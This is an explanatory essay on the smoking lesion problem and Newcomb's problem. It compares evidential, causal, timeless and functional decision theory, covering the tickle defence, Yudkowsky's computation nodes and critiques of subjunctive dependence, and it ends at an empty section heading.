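# Timeless decision theory and the smoking lesion problem

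## The smoking lesion problem and the two standard theories

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when she is unsure what her acts will lead to. In it, smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a hidden bodily condition causes both, and smoking itself does no harm. Philosophers have used the case since about 1980, mostly against evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule that you should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your performing it. Under its rival, causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act with the highest expected utility when you let only the act's causal effects vary. A follower of CDT smokes, while a follower of EDT, on the usual account, refrains and so gives up a harmless pleasure.

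In Newcomb's problem, a closely related case, many people prefer EDT's answer. Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2010, and its successor functional decision theory (FDT), which he and Nate Soares published in 2017, aim to give the attractive answer in both cases. This is difficult because many decision theorists hold that the two are the same problem.

### The problem and its history

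Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put figures on the case in *Functional Decision Theory*. An arterial lesion makes the people who have it love smoking, and 99% of the time it gives them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion, and smoking does not cause cancer in this example. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, even if she dies soon afterwards, and escaping death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. The dollars stand for utility, so the diminishing value of extra money doesn't affect the example.

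Cases with this structure predate the smoking version. Robert Nozick included two, without naming them, in the 1969 paper that introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper described King Solomon, who wants to send for another man's wife. In Yudkowsky's retelling in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Solomon knows that charismatic rulers rarely do such things and are rarely overthrown, while uncharismatic rulers often do them and are often overthrown. He also knows that sending for the woman does not cause the revolt. Uncharismatic rulers lose their thrones because of their "sneaky and ignoble bearing". Brian Skyrms supplied the smoking version in 1980, and the whole class is now often called Solomon's problem. Yudkowsky prefers an example with chewing gum because real smoking does cause lung cancer and readers have trouble forgetting it.

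### Two ways to calculate

Both theories rank acts by expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up. They disagree about which probability to use. EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability, that is, how likely the outcome is given that the agent does *a*:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

Suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and no one else does. Then a smoker has a 99% chance of cancer, and a non-smoker has a 1% chance.

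- Smoke: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000
- Refrain: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

The EDT agent therefore refrains, by a wide margin. She would refrain even if smoking were a much weaker sign of the lesion. Each percentage point that smoking adds to the probability of the lesion adds 0.98 of a point to the probability of cancer, which costs $9,800 in expected utility. Smoking gains her only $1,000, so a rise of little more than a tenth of a percentage point in the probability of the lesion is enough to keep her from smoking. Anyone who wants to show that an EDT agent would smoke must therefore remove the correlation almost completely.

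CDT replaces the conditional probability with the probability under an intervention:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | do(ACT = a)) × U(outcome)

The *do* notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Intervening on a variable means setting its value and cutting its links to its own causes, then recomputing only the variables downstream of it. The lesion is upstream of smoking, so setting the act to "smoke" doesn't change the probability of the lesion or the probability of cancer, which we call *c*.

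- Smoke: (1 − c) × $1,001,000 + c × $1,000 = (1 − c) × $1,000,000 + $1,000
- Refrain: (1 − c) × $1,000,000

Smoking is better by $1,000 whatever *c* is. For instance, an agent who thinks there is a 50% chance that she has the lesion compares $501,000 for smoking with $500,000 for not smoking.

CDT was originally formulated without graphs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Gibbard and Harper developed an idea that Robert Stalnaker had put to David Lewis in a 1972 letter. Stalnaker's idea was to replace the probability of cancer given that I smoke with the probability of the statement "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer". Skyrms and Lewis instead listed the possible combinations of factors the agent can't influence, worked out how well each act does under each combination, and averaged the results. All of these versions give the same advice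 in cases like this one. Gibbard and Harper called the quantity that EDT computes an act's "value", meaning how welcome the news of the act would be, and argued that only the causal quantity deserves the name "expected utility".

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) quotes Lewis's description of the EDT agent's behavior as "an irrational policy of managing the news". The charge is hard to answer here, because refusing to smoke does nothing for the agent's arteries and deprives her of a cigarette.

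### Newcomb's problem and the claim of shared structure

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already left, after putting the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if he predicted that she would take that box alone.

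Set side by side, the two problems have the same payoffs:

| | Opaque box full, or no cancer | Opaque box empty, or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, or refrain | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes, or smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The EDT calculation carries over unchanged, with an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two. The CDT argument also carries over, because the contents of the box are fixed and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever they are. Two-boxing therefore *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it is better in every state of the world that the agent cannot affect.

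People disagree far more about Newcomb's problem than about the smoking lesion. One-boxers point out that people who take one box tend to leave with a million and people who take two tend to leave with a thousand. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality, which is bad luck for rational people but no argument against them. The dispute might have gone no further if Newcomb's problem were the only test case, but the smoking lesion gave causal theorists a second one, in which EDT's advice looks foolish and nobody rewards irrationality.

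Gibbard and Harper claimed that Newcomb's paradox has the same structure as Solomon's case. Yudkowsky and Soares map it onto the smoking lesion problem. A disposition to take two boxes corresponds to the lesion, the prediction to the cancer, an empty box to death, and the predictor's rare mistakes to the rare carriers who stay well and non-carriers who get cancer. In both problems, something earlier that the agent's physical act cannot affect has settled whether she gets the million, and she can only decide whether to take a sure thousand. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent agent must either take both boxes and smoke or take one box and refrain. Since refraining seems absurd to nearly everyone, this amounts to an argument for taking both boxes.

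Nozick had already challenged one-boxers to name the difference between Newcomb's problem and his other two examples that justifies ignoring dominance in the first and obeying it in the others. Though a two-boxer himself, he was careful about how much this challenge could prove. In the passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he warns against forcing a verdict in an unclear case by pointing to a similar clear one. If the one-boxer can't find the difference, the person pressing the analogy still has to explain why one case seems clear and the other doesn't. Yudkowsky reports that two-boxers have mostly replied that the apparent difference is a psychological illusion. This is a possible explanation, but it assumes that the cases have the same structure, which the one-boxer doubts.

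### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT had a different reply. They argued that the calculation giving $11,000 and $990,000 leaves out something the agent knows. The lesion presumably causes people to smoke by making them want to, and people tend to notice when they want a cigarette. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, lays out the argument while discussing the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who endorses it. If the agent feels the urge, she can infer before smoking that she probably has the lesion. If she feels no urge, she probably doesn't have it. Either way, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so an EDT agent has no reason to pass up the $1,000. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, the "tickle" being the urge.

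The argument relies on what probability theorists call screening off. One fact screens off a second from a third if, once you know the first, learning the second no longer changes the probability of the third. Writing T for the urge:

P(lesion | T and smoke) = P(lesion | T and refrain) = P(lesion | T)

This holds if the lesion influences smoking only through the urge, because once the agent knows she has the urge, smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion. If the urge makes the lesion 90% likely, her chance of cancer is 89.2% whether she smokes or not, and EDT values smoking at $109,000 and refraining at $108,000.

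Philosophers have challenged both premises of the argument. Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed answers that the agent's real option in such a case is *trying* to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz agrees, but he rightly worries more about the premise that the agent knows her own desires. EDT requires her to choose the option that maximises expected utility given her desires, and she could do that reliably without being able to report them. Lewis made a related complaint in 1981, that some agents lack this self-knowledge and a theory of rational choice should give them sound advice too.

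Ellery Eells generalised the defence so that it no longer needed a distinctive itch. He argued that a rational agent's choice comes from her beliefs and desires, so a lesion that influences the choice must do so through them. If she knows what they are, she learns nothing more about the lesion from her choice. Paul Horwich pointed out that she might know her beliefs and desires but not how they lead to a choice. If she doubts that she maximises expected utility, for example, her choice could still be evidence about the lesion.

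In 1984, Eells answered with the meta-tickle defence, which treats deliberation as a process that takes time. Roughly, the agent does a first calculation and notices which way she is leaning. The leaning is itself a symptom, so she revises her probability for the lesion and calculates again. With each round, the final act becomes weaker evidence of the lesion, and once the remaining correlation is small enough, the $1,000 determines her choice. She can do this without feeling a craving, but not without some view of her own mind. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Eells's own condition that the decision maker "monitors" the relevant aspects of his deliberation, for example by knowing what he believes and wants.

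Ahmed suggests that deliberation can supply the missing knowledge, since an agent who decides to smoke becomes confident that she will. Schwarz objects that this confidence comes either too late or too early. If she is certain that she will smoke, she has already made up her mind, and the expected utility of refraining is undefined because it is conditional on an event of probability zero. If she is only fairly confident, smoking is still evidence that she has the lesion. The objection seems sound as long as she learns only how likely she is to smoke. It is weaker if she notices the pull towards smoking and the lesion works only through that pull, because a half-formed decision may then already have given her all the available evidence about the lesion.

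Ahmed also has an argument that assumes less self-knowledge. Suppose that EDT recommends refraining, that the agent knows smoking would be the worse news, and that she knows that if she refrains it will be for this reason. Then refraining is evidence only that she is the kind of person who acts on such reasons. It gives her no evidence about her genes, so smoking was not worse news, which contradicts the assumption. Schwarz replies with a modified case. Carriers of the gene want to smoke so badly that they prefer smoking with cancer to health without cigarettes, and all of them smoke. The agent is not a carrier but doesn't know it. If she refrains, she can be highly confident that she is free of the gene, so an EDT agent refrains. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply here because she no longer knows whether smoking would be bad news given her own preferences. But the case requires her to be unsure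 whether she has an irresistible craving, and Schwarz admits some doubt that it is coherent, a doubt that others have raised about the original problem.

### What the defence costs a one-boxer

Eells's argument also leads EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which should worry anyone drawn to EDT because it takes one. The agent's beliefs and desires cause her choice, and the predictor based the prediction on them. If she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The opaque box is then equally likely to be full whichever act she considers, so two-boxing comes out ahead by $1,000. Eells accepted this result and thought it a merit of EDT that it could reach CDT's recommendations without any theory of causation. Yudkowsky and Soares are more critical. They say the meta-tickle defence can be seen as pushing the agent's probability of one-boxing to zero,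 after which she can't evaluate one-boxing at all. According to the *Encyclopedia*, J. Howard Sobel doubted that this argument reconciles EDT with CDT in every problem, and added that even where EDT gets the right answer, it does so for the wrong reasons.

The reconciliation has a limit that might help the one-boxer. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, rebuilds the defence with a more careful model of deliberation and calls his proposal modest. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he allows that EDT and CDT can still give different recommendations if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does. Ahmed's position is somewhat similar. Weirich (2015), in a review, describes Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* as a defence of EDT. Schwarz reports that in this book Ahmed lets the EDT agent smoke and also has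 her cooperate in some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis argued in 1979 that when the players think alike, each of them faces a Newcomb problem.

So an EDT agent can smoke and still take one box if the lesion works only through states she can detect in herself and the predictor has access to something she doesn't. But if the lesion works through a hidden channel instead, she stops smoking, although smoking is still harmless. And if she comes to know herself as well as the predictor does, she takes both boxes. Her answers depend on how much she knows about herself, and it is hard to believe that this is the difference Nozick was asking for.

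## How timeless decision theory reaches its answer

### The precommitment test

Yudkowsky looks for Nozick's missing difference by moving the choice to an earlier time. Suppose a CDT agent can make an unbreakable resolution before the predictor examines him. If he resolves to take only the opaque box, the predictor will see this and put the $1,000,000 in it. Because the resolution causes the money to be there, CDT recommends making it, even though the agent expects to wish later that he could take both boxes.

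In the chewing-gum version of Solomon's problem, a gene causes both a tendency to chew gum and fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection. An agent who could resolve in advance to avoid gum would have no reason to, because he would lose the protection and his genes would stay the same. A carrier who chews will do worse than the gum-avoiders around him and may well wish for different genes, but he has no reason to wish for a different way of deciding. A CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem does have a reason to wish for that, which is awkward for the claim that the two problems have the same structure.

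A causal theorist can accept all of this. She regards an early resolution and a late choice as different decisions because only the early one affects the prediction, so she expects CDT to treat them differently. Yudkowsky answers that an agent who decides early to take one box and an agent who decides at the last second receive the same million dollars. He argues that if the outcome of an act doesn't depend on when the agent decided on it, a theory should not advise one thing beforehand and another at the time. He calls a theory that does so dynamically inconsistent.

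EDT has the opposite problem, and he invented a case called Newcomb's Soda to show it. The gum case can't show it, because the agent has had her genes since birth, so even an early resolution to avoid gum could be good news about them. In the soda case, the common cause comes later. A pseudo-random procedure gives half the subjects in a double-blind trial a Chocolate Soda and the other half a Vanilla Soda. Each soda produces a strong but entirely subconscious desire for ice cream of the same flavour, so a subject can only infer the desire from what she picks. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

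An EDT agent choosing her ice cream values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. Before the trial, her chance of getting the Chocolate Soda is 50% whatever she resolves to eat, so a binding resolution to eat vanilla is worth $501,000, and one to eat chocolate is worth $500,000. She would therefore pay beforehand to stop herself from making the choice EDT will later recommend.

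The essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* defends choosing chocolate and denies that EDT is inconsistent here. It argues that if the earlier subjects had also made binding resolutions, an evidential reasoner should resolve to choose chocolate too. But this follows only if a resolution made before the trial predicts a pseudo-random assignment made after it, which would be a different and much stranger experiment.

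The soda case also counts against a compromise Nozick suggested in 1993, in which people weigh causal and evidential expected utility together. With a 90% accurate predictor, Newcomb's problem has exactly the same figures as the soda case, so any weighting that favours one box must also favour chocolate. Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box and settled on vanilla, though one of these first said chocolate. The fourth took both boxes and vanilla. Yudkowsky admits that the sample is small, but it suggests that some people who take one box are not following EDT, even roughly.

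### A node for the computation

Yudkowsky therefore wants a theory under which an agent makes the same choice it would have committed to beforehand. TDT keeps Pearl's causal graphs and adds a new kind of node, which Yudkowsky introduces with an example about calculators.

Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment, too far apart for any signal to pass between them before they finish. You have inspected both transistor by transistor, but you haven't worked out the product. A reliable source tells you it is either 669,186 or 669,168. You give each answer a 50% chance, but you are sure the two screens will match.

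An ordinary causal graph can't represent these beliefs. Once you know the full physical state of both machines, including anything they share from being made in the same factory, the graph treats your remaining uncertainties about the two screens as independent. It would give a 25% chance that the machine in Mongolia shows 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168. But you would never bet at those odds. You might pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the Mongolia machine shows the first number, and $1 for a similar ticket on the Neptune machine showing the second, but you wouldn't pay ten cents for a $100 ticket that requires both.

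The solution is to add a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each screen. Nobody can observe this node directly, but you can learn its value from a physical process, such as a calculator or your own work with pencil and paper, and then infer what both screens will show. Yudkowsky denies that this commits him to numbers that exist somewhere and act on machines. The node represents ignorance of a logical fact, and a reasoner who could see every consequence of her beliefs would not need it.

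He then treats a decision as a calculation of the same kind. Someone who deliberates with particular beliefs, desires and options is running a computation with one fixed output, although she doesn't know the output until she finishes. If anything else in the world runs the same computation, the graph needs a node for the output and an arrow to each place where it appears. Yudkowsky calls such a graph a timeless decision diagram. The outline *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes the rule for choosing as "surgery" on this node, which means an intervention in Pearl's sense:

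EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | do(C = a)) × U(outcome)

Timeless decision theory intervenes on C, the output of the computation the agent is now running, whereas causal decision theory intervenes on the physical act. Because C can have arrows to several nodes in the causal graph, intervening on it can make a difference to events that happened before the act.

For Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person who runs as software. The predictor copies Andy, lets the copy choose, and fills the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. Andy and the copy run the same computation, so C has an arrow to each of them. If C is "one box", the copy takes one box, the predictor fills the opaque box, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If C is "two boxes", he gets $1,000. A TDT agent therefore takes one box. For a predictor who makes mistakes, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation to a separate, fallible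 prediction. He calls the reasoning behind this "somewhat ad-hoc", but each option has the same expected payoff as under EDT, so a TDT agent still takes one box.

### Louie and the chewing gum

The chewing-gum case comes with these death rates:

| | Chews gum | Avoids gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Gum lowers the risk in both rows. But most chewers have the gene, so a friend who hears that you have taken up gum has reason to be alarmed. (At one point Yudkowsky says that gum and abscesses are independent once you know whether someone has the gene. His own table contradicts this, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

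Nobody is predicting or copying anyone in this problem, so it isn't obvious why the diagram should include an abstract computation. Yudkowsky introduces one by asking how the correlation could survive in a population that had read the research. CDT agents would all chew gum, with or without the gene, which would remove the correlation. He therefore stipulates that most people are EDT agents who don't use the tickle defence and who avoid gum because chewing would be bad news. The gene makes its carriers prone to abscesses and also makes them follow a different decision theory, which leads them to chew. He calls the non-carriers' computation E and the carriers' computation X.

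In the diagram, the gene has one arrow to throat abscesses and another to the decision about gum. E and X also have arrows to the decision, which follows E in a person without the gene and X in a person with it. The gene has no arrow to E or X because it determines which computation a person's brain runs but can't alter the output of either, just as a manufacturer can choose which multiplication to build into a calculator but can't choose the answer.

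Louie is one of these people, and he may not know whether he has the gene. The following calculation uses Yudkowsky's table, though he doesn't do it himself. Suppose Louie gives himself a 50% chance of having the gene. If he has it he runs X, and if he lacks it he runs E and avoids gum. His risk of death is then:

- If X outputs "chew": 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 11% = 50%
- If X outputs "avoid": 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

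So X should output "chew". The 11% appears in both lines because X's output doesn't affect Louie if he is running E. His chance of having the gene is also 50% in both lines, so chewing doesn't count as harmful under TDT.

The standard theories use different numbers from TDT. In this population all chewers are carriers and all avoiders are non-carriers, so a naive EDT agent compares 89% with 11% and avoids gum. A CDT agent intervenes on the act of chewing, which allows for Louie chewing without the gene, and compares 48.5% with 55%. It chews gum, as a TDT agent does, but its calculation is slightly different.

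Under TDT, if Louie chews, he should still conclude from this that he probably has the gene, and so should anyone watching him. But according to the diagram, a different output of X would not have changed who carries it.

The 50% is odd, however, because only carriers run X in this world. If Louie notices that he is not reasoning as an EDT agent would, he can infer that he is a carrier, and he should then compare 89% with 99%. He still chews, but he is no longer uncertain about his genes, and that uncertainty was what made the choice look difficult.

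### The charge of imagining inconsistent worlds

Yudkowsky thinks the diagram shows a mistake that EDT and CDT share. A naive EDT agent thinks that if only she avoided gum, she would probably not have the gene. To think this, he argues, she has to imagine her own decision changing while the other carriers go on chewing. If they all run X, she is imagining that X has one output in her and another everywhere else. This is like imagining that 678 × 987 is 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune. If she changed the output of X consistently, all carriers and non-carriers would avoid gum, so avoiding it would be no evidence about anyone's genes. She would lose the gum's protection and have no more reason to think she lacked the gene.

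The CDT agent makes the corresponding mistake in Newcomb's problem. He thinks that if he took only the opaque box, it would still be empty. But the copy runs the same computation, so he is imagining that the computation outputs "two boxes" in the copy and "one box" in him. EDT relies on the correlation between gum and gene, which would disappear if the computation had a different output. The correlation between choice and prediction would remain in that case, but CDT ignores it. This explanation is at least the right kind of answer to Nozick's question, because it gives a single reason for treating the two problems differently.

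The charge against CDT is stronger because Andy knows that the copy runs his computation, while the EDT agent in the gum case may not know which computation she runs. If she doesn't know, she can imagine avoiding gum without contradiction, by imagining a world in which X outputs "chew", E outputs "avoid", and she was running E all along. Her mistake, if she makes one, is to choose an act because it would be good evidence about which computation she runs, when choosing it can't make her run a different one. That complaint is reasonable, but it is close to the old objection that EDT recommends managing the news, and it doesn't show that her beliefs are inconsistent.

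Yudkowsky also concedes that TDT agents imagine impossible worlds. A computation has only one output, so any option an agent rejects could not have happened. However, he says a TDT agent doesn't know which worlds are impossible until she has decided, whereas the CDT agent could already see the contradiction. This difference is real, but it is a good argument only against someone who already accepts that the two systems run the same computation.

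He also proposes a practical test. Suppose that abscesses are uncomfortable but not fatal, and that each day brings a new chance of getting one. If an EDT agent without the gene tried chewing gum for a few months out of curiosity, she would get abscesses at the low rate of non-carriers, not the high rate she had predicted for chewers. He thinks this counts against her theory, because scientists shouldn't change their predictions just before an unusual experiment. But she based her prediction on people who chew for the usual reasons. If she knows she is chewing only as an experiment, it seems reasonable for her to expect a different result.

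### Who runs the same computation?

Yudkowsky presents his diagram as only one possible mechanism for Solomon's problem, and it is not the obvious one for the smoking version. *Did EDT get it right all along?* asks whether such a gene changes a person's decision theory, her utility function or the information available to her, and suggests that the smoking lesion plausibly changes the utility function. A TDT agent would still smoke in that case, as long as the output of her computation doesn't affect who has the lesion. But carriers and non-carriers would then be weighing different desires and might all be using the same decision theory, so the explanation in terms of E and X would not describe them.

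Even on that account, someone has to judge which people run the same computation. One carrier asks whether Mary should chew gum to maximise Mary's expected utility, and another asks the same about Norman. These are strictly different questions, but Yudkowsky treats them as the same computation because they become identical when each person says "I". He also allows small differences elsewhere. A predictor who simulates Andy in a blue room can probably predict what Andy will do in a green one, since the colour of the walls does not affect his reasons. This is sensible, but he gives no general rule for judging which differences matter.

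This judgement can matter a great deal, as in a case that *Did EDT get it right all along?* attributes to Caspar Oesterheld. In the case, as described in *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, a study finds that most people who take two boxes have a certain gene and that one-boxers don't. The predictor looks only at your DNA and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you lack the gene. By the precommitment test, this case belongs with chewing gum, because no resolution can change your DNA. Yet the post presumes that most of its readers would take one box.

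Its author expected TDT to take both boxes, because nobody simulates the agent. One commenter disagreed, suggesting that if the people in the study had similar information and reasoned in a similar way, the study serves the same purpose as a simulation, and you should treat their results as a guide to your own. The author asked whether TDT would then become EDT. The reply was that the two would be very similar whenever the evidence is about the unknown output of the agent's own decision process.

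Another commenter distinguished the box problem from the gum problem by how the gene is chosen. If the predictor looks for whichever gene is most common among two-boxers, then the choice made by everyone who reasons alike can affect which gene that is. In the gum problem, nobody looked for a gene common among chewers and then gave its carriers abscesses. This is a plausible reason to take one box and still chew gum, but it depends on how the predictor picks the gene, which the original description left open.

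Yudkowsky postpones a formal statement of the theory because he wants to add further steps related to Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, roughly that an option should still look best on the supposition that you have chosen it. He also leaves open how to assign probabilities to the outputs of unfinished computations, and says that for the moment "ask a human mathematician" will do. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, restates TDT using Bayesian networks, in a version that MIRI, the institute that published Yudkowsky's paper, describes as shorter and more precise. But a precise rule for reading a diagram doesn't determine which diagram to use. Two people could apply the rule correctly to Oesterheld's gene and still disagree, because someone who thinks the people in the study run her computation would take one box, while someone who doesn't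 would take both.

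## How functional decision theory separates a lesion from a predictor

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky's diagrams relied on the idea that running the same computation can link two things that don't affect each other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on it. Newcomb's predictor has this link to the agent if he works from a representation of her, such as a mental model, notes on paper or a computer simulation. A good representation produces the same choice she does, and an imperfect one weakens the link without removing it.

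Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone isn't enough for subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris wouldn't have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the lesion is likewise correlated with the agent's decision without subjunctively depending on it, because nothing in the disease computes whether the agent will smoke.

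FDT tells the agent to choose as if she were setting the output of her own decision function, which we can call D:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | do(D = a)) × U(outcome)

Like TDT, FDT intervenes on an output, whereas CDT intervenes on the physical act. FDT defines the output more precisely than TDT does. The variable D is the output of FDT when its inputs are this agent's beliefs, preferences and graph of dependencies. An agent with different preferences supplies different inputs, so her output needs a separate variable. The definition of D is circular, because the agent's model of the world contains a variable that refers to that same model. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent doesn't need to know the variable's value in advance, and that a theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

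*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents EDT, CDT and FDT as three operations on a graph of Newcomb's problem that has extra variables for the mechanisms behind the ordinary variables. A CDT agent can leave out the mechanism variables because CDT's formula doesn't include them, but an FDT agent needs them because her decision procedure is one of those mechanisms.

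### Two problems, two graphs

Gibbard and Harper claim that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion share a structure, and this is true of the models that EDT and CDT agents use. When Yudkowsky and Soares rename the variables in an EDT agent's model of Newcomb's problem to fit the smoking lesion, the probabilities and the recommendation stay the same. A CDT agent's causal graph also fits both problems, since it has no arrow from taking a box to the prediction or, after the renaming, from smoking to cancer.

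An FDT agent has to draw a new causal graph, with a node D for the output of her decision function. D has an arrow to her act in both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. In Newcomb's problem it also has an arrow to the prediction, but in the smoking lesion problem it has no arrow to the cancer.

To calculate the result, Yudkowsky and Soares first make the problem more precise. The lesion makes people love smoking, so they give the agent, whom they call Fiona, one of two utility functions. If she has the lesion she values smoking at $1,000, and if she doesn't she values it at −$1. She can't tell which utility function she has. Since her preferences are an input to FDT, she might be running either of two decision functions. Call the output of the carriers' function L and the output of the non-carriers' function N. The lesion determines which one controls her act:

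- With the lesion, ACT = L.
- Without the lesion, ACT = N.

Suppose Fiona has the lesion, so she is in fact choosing the value of L. Let *p* be the probability she gives to having the lesion, and *q* the probability she gives to N being "smoke". A carrier's 1% chance of escaping cancer is worth $10,000, and a non-carrier's 99% chance is worth $990,000.

- If L is "smoke": p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
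- If L is "refrain": p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The probability of the lesion is *p* in both lines, because L has no arrow to the lesion. Changing L changes what Fiona does only if she has the lesion, so smoking is worth *p* × $1,000 more than refraining. If *p* is 0.5 and agents without the lesion never smoke, the totals are $500,500 for smoking and $500,000 for refraining. A CDT agent with the same *p* would put the advantage at the full $1,000, because she imagines herself smoking whether or not she has the lesion.

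It is odd that Fiona can use the $1,000 figure in her calculation without inferring from it that she is a carrier. But the recommendation to smoke doesn't depend on her ignorance. If she knew she was a carrier, *p* would be 1, and she would compare $11,000 with $10,000 and still smoke.

FDT's answer does rely on the missing arrow, so it is only as sound as the reason for leaving that arrow out. At a *p* of 0.5, smoking is worth only $500 to her in expectation, so she should refrain if the output "smoke" raised her chance of cancer by more than 0.05 of a percentage point.

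### Where the graph comes from

FDT takes the graph as an input. CDT needs a graph too, but Pearl has described how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares have no similar method for inferring subjunctive dependence, and they call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

The problem is hard because a function's output is a mathematical fact, so an FDT agent, like a TDT agent, has to suppose something impossible when she considers an option she will reject. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) explains the difficulty. Mathematicians use counterpossibles in proofs by contradiction, where they accept whatever follows from the false assumption. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box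 would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

Schwarz also asks what else the agent should vary when she imagines a different output. If FDT's outputs in other decision problems can change too, FDT might recommend an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a mathematician exploring a conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, while Fiona may be almost certain what her function outputs and still has to imagine the alternative. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), published in a philosophy journal, also bases FDT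 on subjunctive dependence. According to Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Levinstein and Soares also admit that FDT needs a better-developed theory of counterpossibles.

Kocurek suggests a way for most people to avoid the problem. An agent can ask what would happen if her decision algorithm, whichever one it is, recommended smoking. This is a possible situation, because she could have had a different algorithm. He argues that an agent following FDT on this reading would still take one box, and would still smoke because her algorithm neither causes nor explains a lesion she has had from birth. An agent who is certain which function she runs, such as an AI system with access to its own source code, still needs counterpossibles. The suggestion makes Fiona's question less mysterious, but she still has to know what depends on her algorithm, and Kocurek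 doesn't claim to have a complete method for finding out.

### Predictors who use a correlate

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor may know nothing about how the agent reasons. He might look only at her nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. He might know how she has behaved in the past, or have painted the transparent box her favourite colour so that she will struggle to leave it behind. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting a choice are like this, so FDT would usually treat the prediction as it treats the lesion and take both boxes. He finds this damaging because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

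Several people who replied to the essay accept that an FDT agent should take both boxes if the predictor uses only nationality. One of them, who works at MIRI, asks whether the predictor relies on features the agent can control through her decision. An Englishwoman who takes one box is still English and has only lost $1,000. This seems right, and it is consistent with Yudkowsky's precommitment test, because no resolution can change where she comes from. Abram Demski, who also defends FDT in the comments, adds that its supporters needn't want to take one box in every problem where doing so would be good news. FDT gives a definite answer in this case, though not the one MacAskill expected its supporters to want.

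Demski then complicates the example by asking why Scots choose as they do. Suppose the agent is Scottish and takes two boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. When she imagines deciding differently, perhaps she should imagine the other readers deciding differently too. That would change the statistics the predictor uses, though a change among 10% of Scots might not alter his prediction.

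A predictor who studies the agent's past behaviour is harder to classify. If the agent made her earlier choices by the same reasoning she is using now, they may depend on the same function as her current choice, and she may have a reason to take one box. If she made them out of habit, they probably don't depend on that function. FDT needs a rule for which past choices count before it can give a determinate answer, and it lacks one.

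### Between a lesion and a predictor

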